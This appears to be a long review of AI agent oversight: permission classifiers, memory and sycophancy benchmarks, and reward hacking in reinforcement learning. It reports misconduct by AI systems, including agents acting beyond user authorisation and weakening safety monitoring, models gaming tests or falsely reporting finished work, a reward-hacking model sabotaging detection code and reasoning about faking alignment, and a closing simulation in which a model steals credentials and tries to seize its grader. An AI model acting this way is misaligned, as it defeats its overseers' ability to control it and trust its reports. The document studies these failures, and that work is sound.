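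The reasons the study gives for interruptions make this reading less reassuring. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and smaller shares came from people who wanted to take the next step themselves or already had what they needed. Such interruptions show that people are following the work, but they are not good evidence that people are catching dangerous commands. They also come too late if the agent has already deleted the database.

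The same study covered almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic had Claude make these judgments from limited context and found that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, which are the hardest to supervise.

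### A classifier in place of the user

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced as a research preview in March 2026, uses another Claude model as a classifier to approve or block Claude Code's actions. Claude Code can read files, or edit them inside the current project, without approval, because reading changes nothing and edits are easy to undo. Riskier actions, such as running a shell command or contacting a website, need the classifier's approval first.

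The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check that errs on the side of blocking. If the check flags an action, the model reasons through the case before making a final decision. The default rules block more than twenty kinds of action, including deleting data in bulk, sending private data to outsiders and switching off logs.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that engineers removed Claude's explanations so that it could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. They also removed the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. A separate program scans that material for prompt injections and adds a warning for Claude if it finds one.

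When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. The software goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In an example Anthropic gives from its own offices, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and prepared deletions that would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

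Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 actions from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. It missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. OpenAI's agents have made similar mistakes. In October 2026 the company reported that some had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

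The engineers designed auto mode for people who had been skipping permission prompts. They wrote that it was a large improvement for that group but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checked every action. Anthropic's announcement of the preview, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended that users continue to use isolated environments because the classifier might still allow risky actions.

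On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. This mostly affected people who had left the original prompts on. Users who had chosen another default, including no prompts at all, might see one message inviting them to switch. Anthropic was now recommending the classifier to the people for whom its engineers had thought it might be a step backwards, so it needed evidence that few of them were checking the prompts carefully.

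### Tired people compared with the classifier

Anthropic's main evidence was an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

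In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and the reverse happened in only six. If Anthropic had kept both checks, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the human check would have added almost nothing to the classifier. This suggests that a person's approval was not providing much safety.

Tiredness explains only a small part of the result. The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but even early on, they approved more than four out of five. Perhaps they did not understand the commands, or trusted Claude from the start. They also had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects, so the experiment probably understates how careful those programmers are.

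Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and because a model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how common harm was across all sessions.

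The classifier's errors varied by test. Apollo Research, a British company that evaluates AI systems, supplied some of the attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing the first set. Across all of Apollo's attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, the share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

| Test of the classifier | Dangerous actions it missed |
|---|---|
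| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands in the experiment with testers | 11% |
| Apollo's attacks, after Anthropic's improvements | 7% |

In the prompt-injection test by Trajectory Labs, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks even without the classifier, so the test shows little about how much auto mode adds. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex with a similar automatic reviewer, let through 5.83% of attempts. OpenAI was thus also selling an agent in which software could take over the reviewing.

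The results are strong evidence that the classifier catches more of the obviously dangerous commands than a typical person who has to approve everything. They do not show that the classifier had to take over the decisions users used to make. Anthropic could have used it to filter out safe actions and asked users about only the suspicious ones. The testers had to approve a stream of routine commands, so their results do not show how well people would judge a few unusual ones. Gusto, a customer that adopted auto mode, found that the classifier blocked something in only about 10% of sessions, so this design might not have produced many prompts.

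But it would have interrupted the work, which Anthropic openly wanted to avoid. Auto mode makes it more practical to leave an agent running for hours. At businesses that adopted it, auto mode users completed about 25% more code changes. By 2026 Anthropic had found that people were spending an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, so the prompts were slowing work in a large and growing business. The safety data and the commercial interest both supported the same decision, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

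On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week. The data it had published came from Claude Code. Programmers can test and review code before releasing it, as Anthropic had pointed out in its autonomy study, but an email to the wrong customer can do harm as soon as the agent sends it. Anthropic said it had strengthened auto mode across all its products, but the published experiment does not show how well the classifier judges emails or payments.

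### What other developers disclose

Most of the figures on Claude's agents come from Anthropic itself, but many developers publish far less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents and found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) that covered the agent itself rather than just the model inside it. Claude Code was the only one with information on all eight safety topics the index examined.

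An agent's safety depends on its tools, its memory and the rules about what it may do without asking, as well as on the underlying model, so a report on the model alone is not enough. These rules varied widely. Some coding agents asked for confirmation before they edited files or ran commands, while several browser agents asked only at risky steps such as payments. The researchers found that once a user gave Perplexity's Comet browser a task, it worked on its own and the user could not take part until it finished. Four agents had no documented way for a user to stop them.

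Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so a missing entry means only that they found no public evidence of safeguards, which the company may still have had. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 produced substantive comments. The Index also describes the products as they stood on 31 December 2025, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default.

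## Memory between conversations: from Bing's turn limits to assistants that remember

Early chatbots forgot each conversation when it ended, mainly because nobody had yet built a way to save notes for them. Eric Drexler had proposed erasing a system's memory between tasks as a safety measure, but there is little sign that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had this in mind when they released their early chatbots. When they later added memory, they removed a default that had protected people, though they probably hadn't chosen it for safety.

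In February 2023, after its new Bing chatbot gave disturbing replies in long conversations, Microsoft limited how long a conversation could run before the user had to clear it and start again.

### Bing Chat's turn limits

Bing Chat was a chatbot in Microsoft's search engine that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft opened it to a limited group of testers in February 2023, and within days they were posting screenshots of strange conversations. TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers* described one in which the chatbot called a user an "enemy" and asked them to stop talking to it. In another, it described itself as "perfect" and never wrong.

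Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that sessions of 15 or more questions could go wrong. It suspected that this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model tended to copy users' tone.

The way a chat works helps explain both problems. The model does not remember even the previous message. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains that the software sends the model the recent conversation again with every new message. After twenty hostile exchanges, much of the text the model has to continue is hostile, including some that it wrote itself.

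On 17 February Microsoft capped conversations at five turns per session and 50 turns per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Users had to clear the conversation at the end of each session "so the model won't get confused", Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. It expected few people to mind, because the vast majority found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

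Microsoft's April 2023 account of responsible AI at Bing listed the cap among the company's measures against harm, next to content filters and the requirement to sign in. The cap therefore counts as a design limit that Microsoft adopted at least partly for safety, although it sounds more like quality control.

Microsoft started to relax it five days later. In Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*, the company explained that many users wanted longer chats back and that it was working on how to do this responsibly. The cap then rose quickly:

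| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| Five days later | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft explained the later increases only briefly. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* noted that the company moved to eight turns without a press release. Digital Trends quoted Yusuf Mehdi, a marketing chief at Microsoft, who justified the March rise to ten by saying that engineers were making steady progress on quality. The company announced the next rise, to 15, alongside a change to make replies faster, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* (2023). The step to 20 was a weekend test "to see how things go", according to a Bing vice president quoted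 in gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, though Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) listed it as the current limit the following Monday. In June, Microsoft's head of search presented the rise to 30 simply as "good news", according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

Microsoft relaxed its limit more carefully than OpenAI did when it let users connect Codex to the internet after 18 days. Microsoft raised the cap a little at a time and could have lowered it again if the disturbing replies had come back. It also added a counter that showed users how close they were to the limit, and a setting for the chatbot's tone. But it publicly explained the changes by citing what users wanted and general improvements in quality, and outsiders can't tell from that how often a 20-turn conversation still went wrong.

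Microsoft later used the cap to distinguish free from paid service. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* reported in January 2024 that free users of Copilot, the new name for Bing Chat, no longer had a daily limit. On 2 April, Microsoft removed the limits on the number and length of chats for business customers who paid for Copilot. In a table from the middle of that year, Microsoft's *Features in Copilot* listed a limit of 30 turns per chat for work accounts without a subscription and no limit for those with one. Subscribers also got a newer model, which may have coped better with long chats, but the sale of unlimited turns suggests that Microsoft did not consider chats of more than 30 turns dangerous.

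Microsoft also moved away from making the chatbot forget past conversations. In May 2023, three months after it began requiring users to clear the conversation, the company announced that it would save chat histories, one of the two features users had requested most. It was also exploring ways to bring "context from a previous chat into new conversations".

### How ChatGPT remembers

OpenAI was the first to introduce memory between conversations. On 13 February 2024 it began testing the feature with a small share of ChatGPT users, so that people would not have to repeat themselves. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a parent who mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish. When she later asks for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

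The model itself learns nothing about the toddler. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, describe the three steps that such systems commonly use:

1. Extraction: a language model reads the conversation and writes short statements about the user, such as "has a toddler who loves jellyfish". The software stores them.
2. Retrieval: when the user starts a new conversation, the software looks for stored statements that seem relevant. Some systems skip the search and take everything.
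3. Formatting: the software adds the statements to the model's input, often as a bulleted list, before the user's new question.

Extraction discards most of the conversation, including the reasons somebody gave for a view and whatever the assistant said in reply.

OpenAI extended memory to all free and paying users of ChatGPT's main plans by September 2024. On 10 April 2025, it let ChatGPT draw on all of a Plus or Pro subscriber's past conversations as well as the list of saved facts. Free users got a lighter version in June, based on recent conversations. OpenAI did not explain the method in detail. In a comment on Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), the writer Gwern concluded from people's experiments that it combined retrieval with a written summary of the user. In those experiments, ChatGPT either recalled something from another conversation or did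 not, whereas a model retrained on each user's chats would probably have had vaguer recollections.

ChatGPT's memory was on by default, but users could switch it off, view and delete saved facts, or open a temporary chat that neither used memory nor added to it. OpenAI acknowledged that memory raised new questions about privacy and safety. It said it was working to reduce bias and had steered ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details, such as facts about a user's health, unless the user asked it to.

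The safety reasons OpenAI gave in 2024 were therefore mostly about privacy. After it withdrew an excessively flattering version of ChatGPT in spring 2025, OpenAI reported that memory had in some cases worsened sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the cost of accuracy. It had no evidence that memory did so generally.

By October 2026, ChatGPT's memory could draw on past chats, saved facts, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT could also use remembered details in its web searches, for example by adding a user's diet to a search for restaurants. This was a considerable change from July 2025, when OpenAI kept memory off in ChatGPT agent for security.

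Users have more controls than in 2024, but the controls are harder to use well:

- A summary shows what ChatGPT may use about them, but it can leave things out.
- A list of sources under some answers shows which chat or email contributed, but not necessarily every one that did.
- Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring a fact up less, without deleting it. To remove it completely, a user may have to delete the saved fact, the original chat, any file that contains it and the connection to an app.
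- A temporary chat still adds nothing to memory. But it can now use existing memories, unless the user chooses an unpersonalised chat before starting.

OpenAI leaves its newest version of memory off by default for health-care customers and some others in regulated industries, and tells them not to enter protected health information when they use it. Everyone else has to decide for themselves what is too sensitive. Even with memory off, OpenAI can still use earlier context under a limited safety exception for "rare, high-risk situations".

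Google and Anthropic also added memory to their assistants. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces Gemini's memory to a Google release note from November 2024 and Claude's to Anthropic's September 2025 announcement of memory for teams at work. ChatGPT may extract facts at each turn of a conversation, while Claude does so at the end of a session. But instructions that people have extracted from all three assistants suggest that they usually give the model a fixed set of memories when a conversation starts.

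Some customers missed memory when they didn't have it. In April 2025 a commenter on Herd's essay wrote that he had moved from ChatGPT to Claude and the French assistant Le Chat to support the companies behind them, but missed the memory file. As the file filled up, ChatGPT had seemed to him more intelligent and more human, and had "appeared to share my values and interests", which could be good personalisation or sycophancy.

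### Tests of memory and sycophancy

Four groups of researchers tested this in 2026. Bensal and colleagues, who work at the AI company Writer, built a set of 598 questions called MIST. About two-thirds are on science and medicine, and the rest are moral dilemmas on which people broadly agree. For each question, a language model invented a mistake a user might plausibly make. Two more models then played out a short conversation in which the user expressed the mistaken view to an assistant.

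The researchers next put the original question to the model being tested. In one condition it received the whole earlier conversation, and in three others it received only what a commercial memory system had saved from it. They counted how often a model that could answer correctly on its own switched to the user's wrong answer. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
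|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

All five models tested were more sycophantic with memory. The paper's headline figure, "up to 40% higher", must mean percentage points, because the relative increases were far larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate rose from 1.6% with the conversation to 40.2% with Mem0, about 25 times as high.

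The cause was mostly extraction, which tended to save what the user had said and drop the assistant's correction. When the assistant in the first conversation criticised the user's moral view instead of supporting it, Mem0's rate barely changed (43.7% to 42.1%), but the rate for Zep, which keeps some of the assistant's side, fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. If the user then admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. Memories of the user's correct beliefs also helped models correct their own wrong answers, so memory made the models follow the user whether the user was right or wrong.

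When the researchers replaced Mem0's extracted facts with a short summary of both sides of the conversation, sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and the model did slightly better on a separate test of recall. This suggests that better engineering could remove much of the harm, although 12.8% is still about twice the rate with the full conversation. The researchers also warned that the summaries would probably get worse as conversations accumulated, because they had no way to reconcile old information with new.

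*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that extraction is the whole problem. It tested seven memory systems with two models. On factual questions, the sycophancy rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 18.7% without memory to between 32.0% and 42.7% with it, and accuracy fell by at least 11 points. Giving the model the full past dialogue instead raised the rate to 32.7%, within the same range, so in this test the user's old opinion increased sycophancy even when no context had been lost. Part of the difference from MIST may be that GPT-5.2 is better at ignoring irrelevant opinions than the models Xiang and colleagues used.

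In the same study, a general warning to be careful with memory was a poor fix. It helped when a user's preference conflicted with the evidence, but it made the model 13 to 21 points worse at using memory when it should. Asking the model "Are you sure?" mostly made matters worse.

For PersistBench, Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models a list of invented memories about a user, followed by a question. In half of the 400 risky cases, the memories had nothing to do with the question. The other half tested sycophancy, with memories containing a belief or trait that should not have affected the answer. The median failure rate was 53% in the first half and 97.8% in the second. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates, at 4% and 59%, while Gemini 3 Pro failed every sycophancy case.

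These numbers depend heavily on the benchmark's design. The researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept the ones that worked best. They also gave each model three tries and counted a failure if any answer was bad. The benchmark is useful for comparing models, and a control test showed that removing the memories greatly reduced the failures. But its results do not mean that 97.8% of answers from an assistant with memory are sycophantic.

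Its most useful result may be the trade-off it found in a simple remedy. When the researchers let through only memories that closely matched the question, average sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures on questions that needed memory rose from 20% to 97%. At that setting, users would have been almost as well off with memory switched off.

### When agents write their own notes

In the first three studies, the researchers or a separate program decided what to remember. Some newer agents decide this themselves. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, studied 16 models in two such systems, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, which write profiles, notes and reusable instructions during a conversation. In the first chat, a user made a claim. The researchers then deleted the conversation but kept the agent's notes, and asked three neutral questions in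 a new chat.

In one case, a user insists that it is never right to throw possessions away and asks for a keep-everything method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent notes the preference. In the next chat, the user asks for a guide to help a client declutter, and the agent tells the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and in 35.6% of runs where it had not. The two groups may differ in other ways, since an agent that finds a claim convincing is probably more likely both to save it and to repeat it. However, a strong instruction against saving brought the rate back to the lower level, so the notes themselves seem to contribute. In 38.8% of runs the saved note stated the claim with more authority than the user had, which can turn a passing opinion into a rule.

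Newer models did much better. GPT-5.5's answers relied on the user's claim in 71% of runs in Hermes-Agent and 53% in OpenClaw, compared with 15% and 13% for GPT-6-Sol. Mao and colleagues found that a saved note still more than doubled the newer generations' failure rate, though that rate started lower.

None of the four studies measured ordinary use of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. MIST and MemSyco-Bench tested memory systems that developers add to models, PersistBench supplied memories that did not come from real chats, and Mao and colleagues used two agent frameworks. Every risky case also contained a belief or detail that could mislead the model. Most of what people tell an assistant is probably harmless, like the toddler's jellyfish, and most questions will not involve anything they are wrong about. The tests show how memory can mislead a model, but not how often it does so in ordinary use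 or whether users come to harm. The companies could learn more by comparing similar users with memory on and off.

### What memory does to safety testing

Some alignment researchers worry less about sycophancy, which concerns the user's beliefs, than about the beliefs an AI system forms itself. Herd, writing in April 2025, expected companies to give agents memory because an agent without it is like an employee who can never learn on the job. Most of what such an agent learns would be harmless, such as which folder a report belongs in. But he argued that a new belief can change what a system does even if its values stay the same. For example, an agent trained to be helpful and honest towards people might conclude, after some reflection, that certain AI systems are people too. If it saved that conclusion, it would apply the same values very differently from then on.

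Herd doubted that developers could neatly separate this kind of learning from the useful kind. He also admitted that the evidence was thin, since he knew of no agent with the kind of memory that worried him and had not checked his anecdotes about models whose values seemed to shift. He suggested that researchers could test the idea immediately with simple agents. Mao and colleagues have since done something close to that, and their agents carried new rules from one conversation into another. But a user supplied those rules, and the study does not show an agent changing its own goals by thinking about them.

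The broader subject is continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after its release. Subramani and Arike's 2026 essay series, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, covers it at length. The third essay, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes two routes in addition to Herd's. An agent might learn bad habits from its work, much as a salesperson paid for sales can become more manipulative. And if many copies of a model share one memory, a goal that one copy acquires could spread to the others.

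Continual learning would also weaken the tests that developers run before release. Developers can test a new model in thousands of situations, but it is much harder to invent months of realistic memories, in which one event leads to another, to test it with. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns hacking techniques from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons, so that six months later the test results no longer describe the system accurately.

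Bing Chat had a small version of this problem even though it had no memory between conversations. Microsoft admitted that its internal testing would not typically have found the long, intricate chats that went wrong. If a two-hour conversation can take a chatbot outside what its makers tested, years of accumulated notes plausibly could too.

Some of the people who raise this worry also give a good reply to it, which is that people can read an agent's memories if it keeps them in plain language. A monitor can check the notes for alarming conclusions as well as watch the agent's actions, and an agent with a record of what it did can better explain why. The computer scientist Chad DeChant argued in 2025 that giving an AI agent a memory of its own past actions would create serious new risks but could also make the agent easier to understand and control. Mao and colleagues' results give this some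 support. They discovered the inflated claims by reading the agents' files, and editing a saved note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation, though it reduced failures by only about six percentage points.

How much this helps depends on who is reading. ChatGPT's users see a summary that may be incomplete, while OpenAI can presumably see more, and few users will check the summary regularly.

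It also depends on memory remaining text. In their series, Subramani and Arike distinguish notes of limited size from learning that changes a model's weights. Nobody can read those changes, and they could in principle take the model arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested. Subramani and Arike consider it somewhat unlikely that the leading companies will release models that learn this way to the public, especially if written notes prove good enough for most jobs. But if notes fall short and freely available models that learn through their weights become noticeably better at the work, they expect the companies to feel pressure to follow.

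## Reinforcement learning: from judging the steps to rewarding the result

Early proposals for safer AI called for avoiding long-horizon reinforcement learning, as well as limiting memory and web access. Some researchers wanted developers to reward a model for working in ways that people understand and approve of, not just for getting the right result. No leading AI company promised to train its models that way, and since 2024 several have relied heavily on rewarding results. OpenAI and Anthropic do try to follow a narrower rule against rewarding or punishing a model for what it writes in its reasoning, but in 2026 both disclosed that they had broken it by accident.

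### One task, four kinds of training

Suppose a developer wants a model to write a small program that says whether a year is a leap year. The correct rule is that a year must be divisible by 4, but years ending in 00 must also be divisible by 400. The developer has three tests. The program should answer no for 2023, yes for 2024 and no for 1900. Here are two programs that pass all three:

```
def is_leap(year):
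    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

def is_leap(year):
    return year == 2024
```

The first program applies the rule. The second special-cases the tests, so it is wrong about 2028 and every other leap year except 2024. Whether training discourages the second program depends on what the training measures:

- Text prediction makes the model more likely to write what programmers have usually written. Most published leap-year programs are correct, so the model will probably write a correct one, but this training never checks whether the code works.
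- With human ratings, people compare finished answers. Anyone who reads the second program will reject it. In a thousand lines of code the same trick is much harder to spot, so the model may learn to write code that merely looks right.
- Process supervision gives feedback on each step. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, scores how the model recalls the rule, plans the conditions and writes the line. The second program gets a bad score because it is a bad way to solve the problem, whatever the tests show.
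- An outcome reward depends only on the result. A computer runs the tests and gives 1 point if they all pass and 0 if any fails. Both programs get 1.

In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, and training makes each attempt more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the average. Say the model makes eight attempts, of which six fail, one passes by applying the rule and one passes by special-casing the tests. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Each failure is 0.25 below average and each pass is 0.75 above it, so training reinforces special-casing the tests as much as applying the rule.

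Harder tasks make training more likely to reinforce a trick instead of a real solution. If the model finds a real solution once in a hundred attempts and a trick that earns the same reward once in five, the trick will at first get twenty times as much reinforcement. Earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

The developer could catch this trick by adding a test for 2028. But a model that can edit files and run commands could also change the tests or stop the program before they run. OpenAI observed this in a reasoning model, a model that writes out its working before it acts or answers. The company gave the model partly finished software projects and told it to make all the tests pass. During training, the model found two hacks that worked in nearly all its training environments (the tasks together with the software that runs and scores them).

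Even without cheating, a model can learn the wrong lesson from a reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Similarly, a model rewarded for passing tests could learn to write good code or to do whatever satisfies the scorer. The difference shows only when a task requires different actions for each.

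### The proposals to judge the process

Ought, a nonprofit research lab that built AI tools for reasoning, made the fullest early case for supervising process. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers could not learn from earlier launches of the same telescope, but they expected it to work because its plan and parts were well understood.

Ought wanted to build AI systems that people could trust for the same kind of reason. The main difficulty is dividing a long task into short ones that make sense on their own. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help somebody, a system could clarify the question, search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. People could demonstrate each step and give feedback on it without waiting to see whether the patient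 felt better.

Ought expected this to help with tasks whose results come too late to learn from, such as policy decisions with consequences decades away. On safety, it argued that nobody knows how to write down a goal like "don't cause side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so developers reward something measurable that usually goes along with what they want. A capable enough system will eventually corrupt the measurement if that ever becomes easier than doing the job.

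The drawback is clearest in another of Ought's examples, a system that advises a business. A developer could train it on profits, so that it learns whichever decisions look good in hindsight, or train it to imitate decisions that a well-informed supervisor would approve in advance. The second system is much less likely to find a profitable fraud, but it is also less likely to find a brilliant, legal strategy that the supervisor would have dismissed.

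Ought thought most real systems would fall between the two. It placed WebGPT there because OpenAI had split the work into recognisable steps, such as searching and quoting, but let the model learn whichever searches led to highly rated answers.

Anthropic came closest to adopting the idea. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compared outcome-oriented learning to trial and error, and process-oriented learning to having an expert coach. Such a coach cares about the pupil's technique and may not care much who wins a practice match. Human experts would still understand what the system did, because it would have to justify its steps to them. The system would get no reward for succeeding by harmful or incomprehensible means, and its trainers could discourage deception or resource hoarding whenever they saw it.

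Anthropic wrote that limiting training to process-oriented learning "might be the simplest way to ameliorate a host ...". It believed that the method might be the most promising path to safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human ability. Despite this enthusiasm, the company made no commitment. It described the method as one of several research directions and also planned to study what happens when developers mix the two kinds of training.

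In April 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed in the journal *Science* a legal limit on agents that use reinforcement learning to plan over long periods. Governments would prohibit developers from building such agents above a certain level of capability. They argued that a sufficiently capable agent would have a reason to stop people from interfering with its reward. Testing could not settle whether it was safe, they said, because it might behave well during the test, or the test itself might be dangerous. The proposal did not cover all reinforcement learning, and the companies had not previously agreed to such a limit.

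Renouncing reinforcement learning altogether would have been strange for the companies, because they regarded one form of it as a safety method. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, partly to get systems to pursue goals that people can recognise but cannot write down. In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged a debate about whether this work was "really" safety research, since it also made money. Anthropic said that it was, and that the company's later safety methods would have been impossible without it.

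The second stage of training had mostly rewarded models for answers that people liked. After 2023, developers added a great deal of training that rewarded models for results a computer could check.

### Why outcome reward won

Ought had warned that this was likely. A developer who starts with a system of well-understood parts can nearly always improve its overall score by adjusting all the parts together. The parts then gradually lose their separate meanings, and nobody can check them individually. The same thing had happened in image recognition and language processing, where by 2022 the older, more structured systems performed much worse than the newer ones. Ought also noted that OpenAI and DeepMind were better equipped to do outcome-based reinforcement learning than to collect feedback on process.

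In May 2023 researchers at OpenAI reported that process supervision, which gives feedback on every step of a mathematical solution, worked better than feedback on the final answer. But they were training a model to pick out correct solutions rather than write them, and they needed about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps.

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company used reinforcement learning to make the model's long written reasoning more productive, and reported that performance kept improving with more of this training and more time to reason. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, o1 solved 74% of problems on average, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%.

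In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could improve at reasoning with little more than a reward for results. It trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without first giving it worked examples of reasoning. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the response followed the required format. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

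Every answer on that exam is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a simple program can mark it. DeepSeek had also tried scoring the individual steps but gave up because steps were hard to define and hard to check, and the model being trained could easily exploit a second model that judged them.

Results in software are nearly as easy to check as in mathematics, because programmers already write tests. OpenAI trained the first Codex model by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, partly so that it would keep running the tests until they passed. The training also rewarded following instructions closely and writing code in a style that human programmers like.

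Early versions of Codex often claimed to have finished impossible tasks, such as changing code that did not exist. OpenAI responded with more reinforcement learning. It built tasks with missing files and other obstacles, penalised the model when its report did not match what it had done, and rewarded it for admitting that it was stuck. On artificial tests of this kind, Codex correctly said it could not do the job 85% of the time, up from 15%. Improving the reward can therefore correct some of the behaviour caused by a flawed one, as long as somebody has noticed the problem.

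Commercial pressure and technical convenience are hard to separate here. Running a test is cheap, expert review of each step is slow and expensive, and customers pay for code that works. But R1-Zero's results would also have impressed academic researchers with nothing to sell. Developers who accepted the proposals to limit outcome reward would have given up one of their most effective training methods while the harm was still mostly theoretical.

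### What models learn from cheating

Anthropic published better evidence of harm in November 2025, in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. The researchers started with a model trained only to predict text. They gave it documents or instructions describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in environments from Claude's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

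The model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests of other bad behaviour that nobody had trained it to show. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. In half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned privately about pretending to share its makers' aims. Ordinary safety training on chats made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

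The most surprising remedy was inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model went on cheating, but the spread to other bad behaviour fell by 75–90%. Permission probably keeps the model from learning something general about breaking rules when it cheats to earn a reward. The same study found that preventing the cheating or using more varied safety training also worked.

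In August, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) reported a larger experiment in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model in the class of Anthropic's Opus models with large-scale reinforcement learning in 80 real training environments where cheating was possible. They consider the resulting model, which they call Hacker-Opus, a plausible stand-in for what Anthropic might have produced without its considerable efforts to prevent and detect reward hacking.

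Three of their tests were simulations based on the 2026 break-ins:

- In a simulation based on the British AI Security Institute's incidents, the researchers told Hacker-Opus that it had access to the real internet and that nothing outside the test was a permitted target. It attacked an outside organisation's systems even after describing them as real.
- In a simulation of OpenAI's incident, it attacked the service that supplied its software packages, stole passwords or similar credentials, and moved from machine to machine. It used Hugging Face to try to get the answer key, and also attempted to take over the grader.
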